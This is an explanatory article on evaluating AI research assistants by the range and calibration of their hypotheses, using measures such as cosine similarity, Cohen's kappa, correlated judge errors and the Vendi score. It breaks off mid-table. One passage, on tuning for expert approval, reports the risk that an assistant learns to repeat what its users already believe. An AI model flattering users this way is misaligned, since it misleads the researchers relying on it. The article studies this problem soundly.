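# Evaluating AI research assistants on diversity of hypotheses and calibration rather than agreement

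## AI research assistants and the hypotheses they produce

An AI research assistant is a system that uses a language model to propose questions or hypotheses, analyse data or summarise evidence for a researcher. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue any text it receives, which lets it answer questions, write code and draft prose. Developers often judge research assistants by agreement, meaning how closely an output matches an expert's view, a reference answer or other outputs. This works when somebody already knows the answer. At the start of a research project nobody does, so the range of hypotheses the assistant proposes matters, as does its calibration, meaning how closely the probabilities it states match how often its claims turn out to be true.

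### From chat models to research agents

The simplest assistant is a general chat model. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) reports that about 1.3 million people a week discuss advanced science and mathematics with ChatGPT, and that their tasks are concentrated in coding, data analysis, mathematical reasoning and literature review. In *Science at the Frontier* (2026), Liao, Shan and Chatterji, all affiliated with OpenAI, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a research plan that the company offers. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages.

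According to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese press account of the study, 68% of the scientists sent at least three messages that explored or refined a research idea. In about 36% of the idea-related messages, scientists asked ChatGPT to improve an idea they already had, in 35% they brought a specific question, and in 23% they asked the model to propose research questions (the rest fitted no category). The range of ideas the model can produce matters most in that 23%, where scientists have handed over the choice of what to investigate. The percentages are approximate because software sorted the messages and no human read them to check the categories. Every participant was also already interested in using AI. 许 (2026) reports both criticisms in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*.

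Other assistants, such as Asta from the research institute Ai2, specialise in the literature. Ai2's *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?* (2026) describes a dataset of over 258,000 queries from researchers. The queries were seven times longer than traditional searches, and the researchers carried over habits from general chatbots, which suggests that the distinction between a search tool and a chat model matters less to users than to developers.

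In an agent, the language model plans a series of steps, calls other software to carry them out and chooses the next step from the results. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts that recur in such systems: a search of published papers, tools for running code, several agents with different roles (usually including a critic), repeated revision in response to criticism, a shared memory and, in a minority, control of laboratory equipment. Two prominent examples are Google's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the non-profit FutureHouse, and R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program* gives the main claim for each. Google says that Co-Scientist took two days to return a top-ranked hypothesis matching a mechanism that a team at Imperial College London had spent years establishing. Robin proposed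 ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, as a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the retina, and human researchers ran the bench experiments.

Google claims that a hypothesis from its tool matched a known answer. This is good evidence that the tool can find a strong hypothesis, but it doesn't show how varied the rest of the ranked list was.

Agents can now attempt a whole research project, with mixed results. In the July 2026 preprint *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to do everything from the literature review to the finished manuscript. The original researchers scored the two manuscripts 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, according to R&D World. Recurring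 failures included uncreative responses to flaws in the research design and poor backtracking from dead ends. Two projects are a very small sample, but both failures bear on the diversity of hypotheses, since an agent that cannot leave a dead end is in effect limited to one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also reports that frontier agents score below 20% on tasks that ask them to replicate a whole paper, though newer models may since have done better.

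### Question, hypothesis, analysis and conclusion

"The tool widened our thinking" can mean several things, and a hypothetical example helps to separate them. Infections rise on a hospital ward, and the infection-control team asks an AI research assistant for help.

- A *question* names something to find out and leaves the answer open: why have infections risen?
- A *hypothesis* is a possible answer that evidence could count against. Bisht and colleagues, in the instructions they gave to language models, defined it as a "specific, testable, and falsifiable prediction about the relationship between variables". On the ward, one hypothesis is that infections rose because staff wash their hands less often, in which case the increase should be largest on the shifts that use the least hand gel.
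- An *analysis* is the procedure that tests the hypothesis, including every choice about which patients to count and which periods to compare.
- A *conclusion* is a claim about which hypotheses the evidence supports, and how strongly.

An AI research assistant can increase variety at one stage of research and reduce it at another. Suppose a team asks why infections have risen. If the assistant writes twenty different analyses of hand gel use in an afternoon, the team has far more analyses than it could have produced alone, but still only one hypothesis. If the assistant lists ten causes and then ends with a confident paragraph about hygiene, a wide set of hypotheses leads to a narrow conclusion. The question itself can also be too narrow, because it assumes that infections have risen. If the laboratory recently began testing more patients, the team should first ask whether they have.

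Bisht and colleagues give a real example, the search for solid electrolytes, the materials that would carry ions inside a solid-state battery. The generative model MatterGen can propose candidate materials for any property its users specify, but the users must first decide whether conductivity, stability or ease of manufacture limits progress on batteries. The candidates depend on that decision, so a list of thousands can still address only one narrow question.

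An assistant's design also affects the hypotheses it produces. In *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) sort methods for generating ideas with a model into five families: supplying it with outside literature, changing the wording of the prompt, searching through many drafts, having several agents debate, and retraining the model. They judge ideas by their novelty and their value, which covers whether an idea is correct, plausible, feasible or useful. Supplying literature improves value because it ties the output to established facts, but it can narrow the range of ideas. Retrieving the papers most similar to the user's topic keeps the model close to well-studied areas, and they cite evidence that better retrieval often makes outputs less diverse. Searching a graph of linked concepts may do better. In one comparison they report,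 such a system scored 3.83 for novelty, against 2.44 for plain prompting. However, novelty here means distance from earlier work, so a set of ideas can all be novel and still be nearly identical to one another.

Researchers disagree about whether a team of agents produces a wider range of hypotheses than a single model. Shahhosseini and colleagues expect debate and critique to bring up unconventional ideas, though they present this as a tendency, not a measured result. Bisht and colleagues argue, in effect, that a critic can only choose among drafts that the underlying model has already written. They cite an evaluation by Ríos-García and colleagues in which the underlying model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance in task success and the surrounding agent software for 1.5%. These figures do not settle the dispute, because an agent system could change how many different hypotheses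 a researcher sees without changing the rate of task success.

### Three levels of range

The range of hypotheses also depends on which outputs an evaluator considers together. The narrowest level is a single output, such as one list of ten possible causes. At the next level, the evaluator gives the same request to one model many times, or to several models once each, and compares the responses. The widest level covers the outputs of everyone who uses the tools in a laboratory, a profession or a whole field.

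An AI research assistant can give each team more hypotheses while reducing the variety across all teams. In an invented example, fifty hospitals see the same rise in infections. Without AI, each team thinks of three causes, and because the teams have different experience, they come up with thirty distinct causes in total. With AI, every team receives the same ten, so each team has more causes to consider but the group has only a third as many. This variety across the whole group's hypotheses is called pooled diversity, and an evaluator who looks only at individual lists will miss its decline.

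Concern about using chat models for ideas is mostly about this widest level. Elisabeth Bik, a research-integrity consultant, warned that this use could concentrate research on popular topics, according to UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas*. The message logs cannot show whether she is right. 许 reports that Liao called the effect on idea generation an important open question, because nobody yet knows how many AI-generated ideas end up in finished papers.

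### Embeddings and cosine similarity

To compare thousands of hypotheses, evaluators need a way of scoring how alike two texts are without reading them all. Most start from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar content lie close together. A separate program trained on text produces the list. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, none with a plain meaning of its own, but two are enough to show the idea. Let the first number stand for how much a text concerns staff behaviour and the second for how much it concerns water:

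- "Nurses skip hand-washing between patients" has the embedding (5, 0).
- "Staff pick up bacteria at a dirty tap and carry them to patients" has (4, 3).
- "Patients drink contaminated water" has (0, 5).

Each embedding is an arrow from the origin, and cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way. The rule is to multiply the lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two arrows:

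cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (|a| × |b|)

All three arrows have length 5. A score of 1 would mean that two arrows point in the same direction, and a score of 0 means they are unrelated. The nurses and the dirty tap score (5 × 4 + 0 × 3) / 25 = 0.8, so they are close. The dirty tap and the drinking water score 15 / 25 = 0.6, and the nurses and the drinking water score 0.

The measure is better at detecting a text's subject matter than its claims. "Staff wash their hands less than last year" and "staff wash their hands as much as last year" would probably score high, although they contradict each other.

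Bisht and colleagues used this method to study repeated runs. They took 50 papers from a workshop on AI for materials discovery and 52 from the journal *PLOS Biology*, and gave the full text of each to 12 models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6; Gemma 4 31B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview; Kimi K2.6, K2.7 Code and K3; and GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano. Each model proposed a new hypothesis for each paper in ten separate runs. For comparison, the models also did an easier task, in which they read only a summary of the experiments and had to recover the hypothesis behind them. Similar outputs are desirable in that task because it has a definite answer.

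| Average cosine similarity | Materials papers | Biology papers |
|---|---|---|
| New hypotheses, same paper, same model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| New hypotheses, same paper, models from different companies | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| New hypotheses, different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Recovered hypotheses, same paper, models from different companies | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The bottom two rows show how much similarity falls when the model or the paper changes. On the materials papers, moving from a second run of one model to a model from another company lowers the similarity by 0.08, while moving to a different paper lowers it by 0.33. On the biology papers, the drops are 0.07 and 0.46. A researcher who consults a second company's model therefore gains only a little variety.

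The prompt probably made the models' hypotheses more alike, because it told each model to base its hypothesis on a gap or open question identified in the paper. Many papers state their open questions near the end, so all twelve models could easily have drawn on the same closing paragraph. Each run also produced only one hypothesis, so the experiment cannot show how varied a model's list would be if asked for ten at once.

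### Two lists for one ward

The infection-control team does this with two assistants, Tool A and Tool B. Each produces ten hypotheses for the rise. The lists, like the ward, are invented, and they divide up as follows.

| Suspected cause | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Poor hand hygiene | 8 | 2 |
| Contaminated water | 1 | 2 |
| A change in testing | 1 | 2 |
| A change in patient mix | 0 | 2 |
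| A resistant strain | 0 | 2 |

A change in testing would raise the number of recorded infections without more patients falling ill. A change in patient mix means the ward now admits people who catch infections more easily. A resistant strain is one that the usual antibiotics no longer clear.

Both tools produced ten hypotheses, but Tool B's are more varied. Of the 45 possible pairs in a list of ten, 28 of Tool A's share a cause, compared with 5 of Tool B's. This difference alone doesn't show that Tool B is the better assistant. If hygiene is to blame, Tool A's eight hygiene hypotheses, such as empty gel dispensers or untrained agency staff, may help the team identify what to fix, while Tool B offers only two. If the laboratory has already ruled out a resistant strain, two of Tool B's ten hypotheses are no use.

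The comparison also depends on how confident each tool is. Tool B might list all five causes but assign 90% probability to hygiene without any data on hand-washing, and a busy team would read no further. Tool A might offer its eight variants and correctly add that nothing in the ward's records yet favours hygiene over the alternatives. An evaluation of either tool therefore has to check whether it added possibilities worth considering and whether its confidence in each of them fits the evidence.

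## What agreement measures and what it misses

Agreement can mean any of five measurements:

- *Match with a reference answer*: the evaluator has an answer key and counts how often the output matches it.
- *Expert approval*: specialists rate the output, for example on how novel or feasible a hypothesis is.
- *Agreement between raters*: two or more people or programs label the same items, and the evaluator works out how often the labels coincide.
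- *A score from a language model used as judge*: a model grades each output or picks the better of two, in place of a human expert.
- *Consistency*: the evaluator puts one question to several models, or to one model several times, and counts how often the answers coincide.

Only comparison with a reference answer measures accuracy, and only if the answer key is right. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports how 37 models answered more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. On only seven questions did at least 36 models choose the same answer when that answer didn't match the key. In six of those seven, either the key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Without a key, evaluators use the other four measurements, which compare one opinion with another.

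### Cohen's kappa

Two raters can agree often by luck. Suppose an epidemiologist and a microbiologist read the same 100 hypotheses about the hospital ward and mark each one as worth testing or not. Each approves 90. Both approve 82 and both reject 2, so they agree on 84%. That is only two percentage points above chance, because two people who each approved 90% at random would both approve 81% and both reject 1%, for an agreement rate of 82%.

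Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two specialists' kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11, so they agree only slightly more often than expected by chance.

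Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If both specialists had approved half the hypotheses and still agreed on 84, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.68. For this reason Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, prefers to measure the correlation between raters' errors directly. A more basic limit is that two raters who make exactly the same mistakes get a kappa of 1.

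### The argument from several sources

People trust agreement because they reason that a claim is probably right if several sources agree on it. This reasoning assumes that the sources make their errors independently.

Suppose three assistants each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of questions and all three are wrong on 0.2³ = 0.8%. They are therefore unanimous on 52% of questions, and their unanimous answers are right 51.2 / 52 = 98.5% of the time. If their errors are identical, they are always unanimous but right only 80% of the time, so the second and third assistants add no information.

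Most real cases fall somewhere in between. Suppose the three assistants always give the same answer on half the questions, perhaps because they all learned it from the same textbook, and answer independently on the rest. A unanimous answer is then right 86% of the time. A researcher who sees three matching answers cannot tell from the answers alone whether they are 98%, 86% or 80% likely to be right.

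Averaging forecasts relies on the same assumption. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) explains that forecasters make partly independent errors, which cancel out in the average and leave the information they share. Errors that all the forecasters share do not cancel. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses the term "shared-error floor" for the chance that every model settles on the same wrong answer, because no measure of agreement can detect those cases.

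### Correlated errors between language models

Language models learn from overlapping text and their developers train them in similar ways, so their errors may not be independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. They compared models in pairs and counted only the questions both got wrong, because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right. On the smaller leaderboard, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the larger one, the figures were 42% and 13%.

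Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and size. As models improve, their agreement may therefore become less informative about the questions they still get wrong.

These models are from 2025 or earlier, but newer results are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The vote discarded many correct answers because only a minority of models gave them. A team that keeps only hypotheses that several assistants agree on risks discarding correct ones for the same reason.

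The rate that Kim and colleagues used doesn't measure how often two models are both wrong. Two models that are rarely wrong on the same question, but always give the same wrong answer when they are, would score 100%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) defines a broader measure. Each model answers every question five times, which gives 25 pairs of answers per question for any two models. The score is the number of pairs with the same wrong answer divided by the number in which at least one answer is wrong. Since that total includes pairs with only one wrong answer, the score is high only if the models often give the same wrong answer.

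### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models to grade other models' output, and some use a panel of models to make the grades more reliable. Kohli tested a panel of nine: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, the models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people was treated as correct.

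All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 290 of those answers (90.9%) were right. Judges with the same accuracy but independent errors would have been right about 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. Some of the 29 answers counted as wrong may involve sentences on which people reasonably differ, because the answer key was a majority vote.

A standard formula converts the correlation between errors into an effective number of judges:

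n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of each pair, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. People's errors also correlate, but less. Simulated panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges.

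The newest models share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. Using different companies' models did not help much. A panel of six leading models was worth 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small open models raised that to 3.8 because these weaker models made different mistakes. However, they also made many more mistakes, and the enlarged panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

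A high effective number can also mislead. When Hossain and colleagues altered the answer key so that a group of judges who shared a bias was wrong more often, the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0 while the panel's verdicts became less reliable. A small group's shared errors can decide a vote without raising the average correlation across the panel.

Replacing the language model with another kind of automated judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with one alternative, decision models. The two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with human labels, and their errors were correlated.

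Shared errors also distort the scores a judge model gives. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It underrates more accurate models, because it marks correct answers as wrong on questions it would get wrong itself. A judge could likewise underrate a sound hypothesis that it would never have proposed.

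### Expert approval and AI-generated hypotheses

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, tested both expert approval and automated judges on scientific hypotheses. They began with 121,640 preprints (papers posted before journal review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They used o3-mini to extract each paper's central puzzle, background and hypotheses. Twenty-six models then proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. Nineteen were ordinary chat models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, five were reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem before answering, and two were research agents.

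Each author received five of the AI-generated hypotheses for their own paper. They rated how novel and feasible each one was, how likely it was to be true, and how willing they would be to adopt it. Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 of them provided 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

Scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own. For each 0.1 increase in cosine similarity between an AI-generated hypothesis and the author's own, the author's probability rating rose by about a third of a point on a nine-point scale, and the novelty rating fell by about as much. Authors may have had good reason to find similar ideas probable, since they had already studied the question. But they were also more willing to adopt similar ideas than different ones they had rated equally novel, feasible and probable. Tuning an assistant for expert approval may therefore produce one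 that repeats what its users already think.

Approval also depended on what the experts valued and who they were. A one-point rise in an idea's probability rating increased willingness to adopt it more than twice as much as a one-point rise in its novelty rating. Senior scientists were less willing than junior scientists to adopt AI-generated ideas, although the two groups rated the ideas' quality similarly. The ideas in social science received the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability. Nobody tested the hypotheses, so the ratings don't show which were true.

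Automated judges did not reproduce the scientists' ratings well. Bao and colleagues gave the same rating instructions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research. No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any quality, even when the prompt included the scientist's own ideas. The judges gave most hypotheses similar scores, a little above the middle of the scale.

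The researchers also took pairs of hypotheses that one scientist had rated differently and checked whether each judge's preference matched the scientist's. They trained a reward model (a model that scores outputs to match human preferences) from Qwen3-14B, using the scientists' ratings.

| Share of pairs in which the judge matched the scientist | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
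| o4-mini Deep Research, scoring each idea separately | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, asked which idea is better | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an existing reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Reward model trained on biologists' ratings | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Reward model trained on social scientists' ratings | 64% | 62% | 67% |

Guessing would give 50%. Some scores fall below that because the judge often gave both ideas the same mark, which counted as a miss. Direct questions produced better results, but the judges' answers changed when the researchers swapped the order of the ideas or reworded the question.

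For comparison, the researchers used reviews of 26,731 conference submissions and found that two reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time. The models in the last two rows exceed that figure, but the tasks differ. The reviewers judged whole papers, and the reward model had the scientist's own ideas in its prompt. Results also varied by field. A single reward model trained on all four fields agreed with biologists about feasibility only 57% of the time. A perfect score would show only that the model had learned the scientists' preferences, including any preference for familiar ideas.

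The study also measured how varied the hypotheses were. Chat models' hypotheses for the same paper were very similar to one another, while reasoning models covered a wider range. The comparison between reasoning models and human scientists gave no robust result. Every model, including the two research agents, proposed fewer null hypotheses (claims that there is no effect, difference or relationship) than the human authors did.

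Bao and colleagues looked for similar patterns in 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts that reported no null result had been falling, but it rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In medicine, the range of topics first widened and then narrowed. The timing is consistent with AI reducing the number of null results, but it doesn't establish the cause, since much else changed in those years, including the volume of research on Covid-19. The software that detected null results was also trained on examples written by o3-mini, and may be less accurate on real abstracts. In a simulation, suppressing null results reduced a field's knowledge, but the researchers had assumed that greater use of AI would suppress them.

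Some limits apply to the whole study. Only 6% of the invited scientists took part, though they resembled the rest in academic age, publications, citations and earlier use of AI. Each author saw the five most distinct hypotheses that the selection rules allowed, so the ratings may not represent the hypotheses a user would typically get. The models are at least a generation old, and newer ones may do better on any of these measures.

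### Whether approval stays the same over time

An expert may not give the same idea the same rating twice. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate six AI-generated ideas and one written by humans. Typically about three weeks later, the researchers again rated six AI-generated ideas and the same human-written one. Their two ratings of the human-written idea had a reliability of 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings. A change in one person's score clearly exceeded the noise only if it was more than 4.4 points out of 10.

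The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, but this could easily be chance (P = 0.121). The study is therefore better evidence that individual ratings are unstable than that standards drift in the same direction.

Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues adjusted their system to match the first ratings and used it to choose the second set of AI-generated ideas. The new set scored 0.29 points higher. After they subtracted the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea, the gain became a loss of 0.16 points, with an uncertainty range of −0.77 to 0.45. Without the repeated idea, a developer would have reported an improvement. But the correction relies on one idea per person, and a small real improvement is still possible.

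Citations record the approval of a whole research community. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which of two papers from the same field and period would receive more citations. Their best model, based on Qwen3-30B, was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 69.7% before training and 81.6% for GPT-5.4. They then used a model of this kind as a judge to train another model to propose research ideas.

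Citation counts depend partly on how many people already work on a topic. In one example from Tong and colleagues, the judge correctly favoured a paper on an optimisation method, partly because its topic was more enduring than the rival paper's. A model trained on such judgements could learn to propose ideas in popular areas, whether or not those areas most need new hypotheses.

### When agreement is the right test

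Agreement is the right test when a question has one correct answer. If the infection-control team asks how many infections the ward recorded in March, and an assistant gives three different totals from the same spreadsheet, at least two are wrong. Conflicting answers about whether the laboratory changed its testing procedure must also include an error. The team cannot rely on an assistant whose answers to such questions vary.

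Agreement can be informative even when errors correlate. In Kohli's main test, the panel was right on 90.9% of the pairs it judged unanimously and 63.1% of the rest, so disagreement is a useful sign that a person should check the answer. Simple voting is also hard to improve on. When Hossain and colleagues let a program choose among four ways of combining judges' verdicts on eight sets of factual claims, it chose majority vote every time.

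It matters where the agreement comes from. *LLMs as a Jury* finds that repeated runs of one model can indicate confidence better than a panel of different models, but their answer can be less accurate because the runs tend to repeat the same errors. A team checking a fact should therefore prefer asking a second model, ideally one that tends to make different mistakes, to running the first one again, and check the original record if there is one.

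The argument for measuring agreement holds only when the available evidence settles the question. Suppose the team asks an assistant ten times why infections have risen, and it answers "poor hand hygiene" every time. The consistency is reassuring if the ward's records clearly point to hygiene. Otherwise, the ten answers show only which explanation the model produces most readily, and a team that wanted ten hypotheses to investigate has only one.

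## Measuring how varied a set of hypotheses is

Most lists of ten hypotheses contain more than one distinct idea but fewer than ten. Shahhosseini and colleagues note that the field has no standard metrics for generated ideas, so evaluators have borrowed several from ecology and machine learning. Five are relevant here: the count after removing duplicates, the exponential of Shannon entropy, the mean distance between pairs, Rao's quadratic entropy, and the Vendi score. Different measures can rank the same two lists in opposite orders.

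### Counting what is left after removing duplicates

The simplest measure is the number of hypotheses left after removing duplicates. Duplicates rarely match word for word, so the evaluator counts two hypotheses as duplicates if their cosine similarity is above a chosen threshold.

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) counted the distinct ideas produced by an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent wrote 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics in language-model research, such as reducing bias or factual errors. Its prompt listed the titles of all earlier ideas and included an instruction not to repeat them. An idea counted as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea exceeded 0.8, a threshold the researchers chose by inspecting pairs of ideas. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on each topic were distinct. The share of new ideas fell from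 batch to batch, and the total number of distinct ideas levelled off.

Expert reviewers in the same study rated the agent's ideas as more novel than ideas written by human researchers. The two findings are compatible because the reviewers judged each idea separately.

The number of distinct hypotheses depends heavily on the similarity threshold. Among the three ward hypotheses with worked-out embeddings, the dirty tap has a similarity of 0.8 to the nurses and 0.6 to the drinking water. All three count as distinct at a threshold of 0.9, but at 0.7 the dirty tap counts as a duplicate of the nurses, which leaves two.

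With a cutoff of 0.5, the number of hypotheses depends on the order of the list. If the dirty tap comes second, it counts as a duplicate of the nurses, and the drinking water then counts as a duplicate of the dirty tap. Only one hypothesis remains, even though the nurses and the drinking water have nothing in common. If the drinking water comes second, two remain. Si and colleagues compared each idea with every earlier one, so a chain of gradually changing ideas could have counted as a single idea and lowered their total.

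Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, review a version that avoids this problem. It counts the items in the largest group in which every pair is further apart than the threshold. For the ward example, the count is two regardless of the order of the items. The computation becomes impractical for large sets, and the evaluator still has to choose a threshold.

### Shannon entropy over labelled causes

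A count also ignores how evenly the hypotheses are spread across causes. Tool A's list names three causes, but eight of its ten hypotheses concern hand hygiene. Ecologists face the same problem when they measure the diversity of a forest with 98 oaks, one birch and one ash. They solve it with an effective number, which *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) adapts for machine learning. For hypotheses, the effective number is the number of equally common, completely distinct hypotheses that would be as varied as the observed set.

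The evaluator first labels each hypothesis with a category, here its suspected cause, and works out the share pᵢ of the list in each category. The formulas are:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

effective number = exp(H)

H is the Shannon entropy. −ln pᵢ measures how rare a category is. It equals 0 if the category contains the whole list and grows as the category's share shrinks. Entropy is therefore an average rarity. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) informally defines diversity the same way. Taking the exponential turns the average back into a number of categories.

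Tool A's shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so H = 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.1 × 2.303 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.639, and the effective number is exp(0.639), or about 1.9. Tool B has five causes with a share of 0.2 each, so H = 1.609 and the effective number is 5. Effective numbers can be compared as ratios because doubling the number of equally common causes doubles the effective number. Tool B's list is therefore about 2.6 times as varied as Tool A's.

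The weakness of category labels is that two hypotheses either share a category or are treated as having nothing in common. The hypothesis that a dirty tap contaminates nurses' hands belongs partly under hygiene and partly under water, but the evaluator has to pick one.

### Mean pairwise distance and Rao's quadratic entropy

Distances allow for partial overlap. The usual choice for text is cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. For a list of n hypotheses, with dᵢⱼ as the distance between hypotheses i and j, the mean over all pairs is:

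mean distance = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ dᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs with i < j

Mean distance can be compared with entropy by setting the distance between two hypotheses to 0 if they name the same cause and 1 if they name different causes. In Tool A's list, 17 of the 45 pairs name different causes, so the mean distance is 17 / 45 = 0.38. In Tool B's list, 40 of the 45 pairs do, so it is 40 / 45 = 0.89. With these distances, the mean is the chance that two hypotheses picked at random from the list name different causes.

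Rao's quadratic entropy, named after the statistician C. R. Rao, applies the same idea to categories:

Q = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

This is the expected distance between two hypotheses picked at random when the same one can be picked twice. Tool A scores 0.34 and Tool B 0.80, slightly below the means because a hypothesis has no distance from itself. The evaluator can also treat some pairs of categories as closer together than others. If the infection-control team decides that hygiene and water are half as far apart as other pairs of causes, Tool A's score falls to 0.26 and Tool B's to 0.76.

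Average distances change little once a list is varied. Q is 0.80 for five equally common, unrelated causes, 0.90 for ten and 0.95 for twenty, so it rises by less than a fifth while the number of causes quadruples. Converting Q to an effective number with the formula 1 / (1 − Q) corrects this and gives 5, 10 and 20. The same conversion gives Tool A about 1.5, lower than the 1.9 from Shannon entropy because squaring the shares gives more weight to the dominant cause.

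### The Vendi score, from similarities to an effective number

Friedman and Dieng's Vendi score combines the advantages of both approaches. It uses graded similarities, needs no labels, and produces an effective number. The three ward hypotheses can illustrate the four steps of the calculation.

First, write down the similarity of every pair, including each hypothesis with itself. This table is the similarity matrix, K.

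| | Nurses | Dirty tap | Drinking water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Dirty tap | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Drinking water | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

The second step is to find the matrix's eigenvalues. Multiplying the matrix by a list of weights usually changes the proportions between the weights. For certain lists, it multiplies every weight by the same number, which is called an eigenvalue. Here the list (0.8, 1, 0.6) becomes (1.6, 2, 1.2), so one eigenvalue is 2. The other two are 1 and 0.

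A large eigenvalue corresponds to a theme that several hypotheses share. One eigenvalue is 0 because the dirty tap's embedding is exactly 0.8 times the nurses' embedding plus 0.6 times the drinking water's, so it adds no new direction.

Third, divide each eigenvalue by the number of hypotheses, which gives 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The results always add up to 1, so they can replace the category shares in the entropy formula.

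Fourth, calculate the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Here λᵢ are the divided eigenvalues, and a value of 0 contributes nothing. The three hypotheses score about 1.9.

The Vendi score ranges from 1, when all the hypotheses in a list are identical, to the length of the list, when they are all unrelated. If hypotheses with the same cause have a similarity of 1 and those with different causes have a similarity of 0, the eigenvalues divided by the length of the list are each cause's share of the hypotheses, so Tool A again scores 1.9 and Tool B 5.

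Embeddings of real hypotheses would not produce such clean values. All twenty of the tools' hypotheses concern infections on one ward, so even those with different causes would have a good deal in common. If two hypotheses with different causes had a similarity of 0.6 instead of 0, Tool A's score would fall from 1.9 to 1.6 and Tool B's from 5 to 2.9, even though Tool B's list would still name five causes. An effective number of 2.9 from embeddings means that the list is as varied as 2.9 wholly unrelated texts, not that it contains about three ideas.

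Evaluators can also choose how much weight to give to rare items. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score into a family with a setting called the order. With similarities of only 0 and 1, the order has this effect:

| Order | Tool A | Tool B | What determines the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | The number of causes, however rare |
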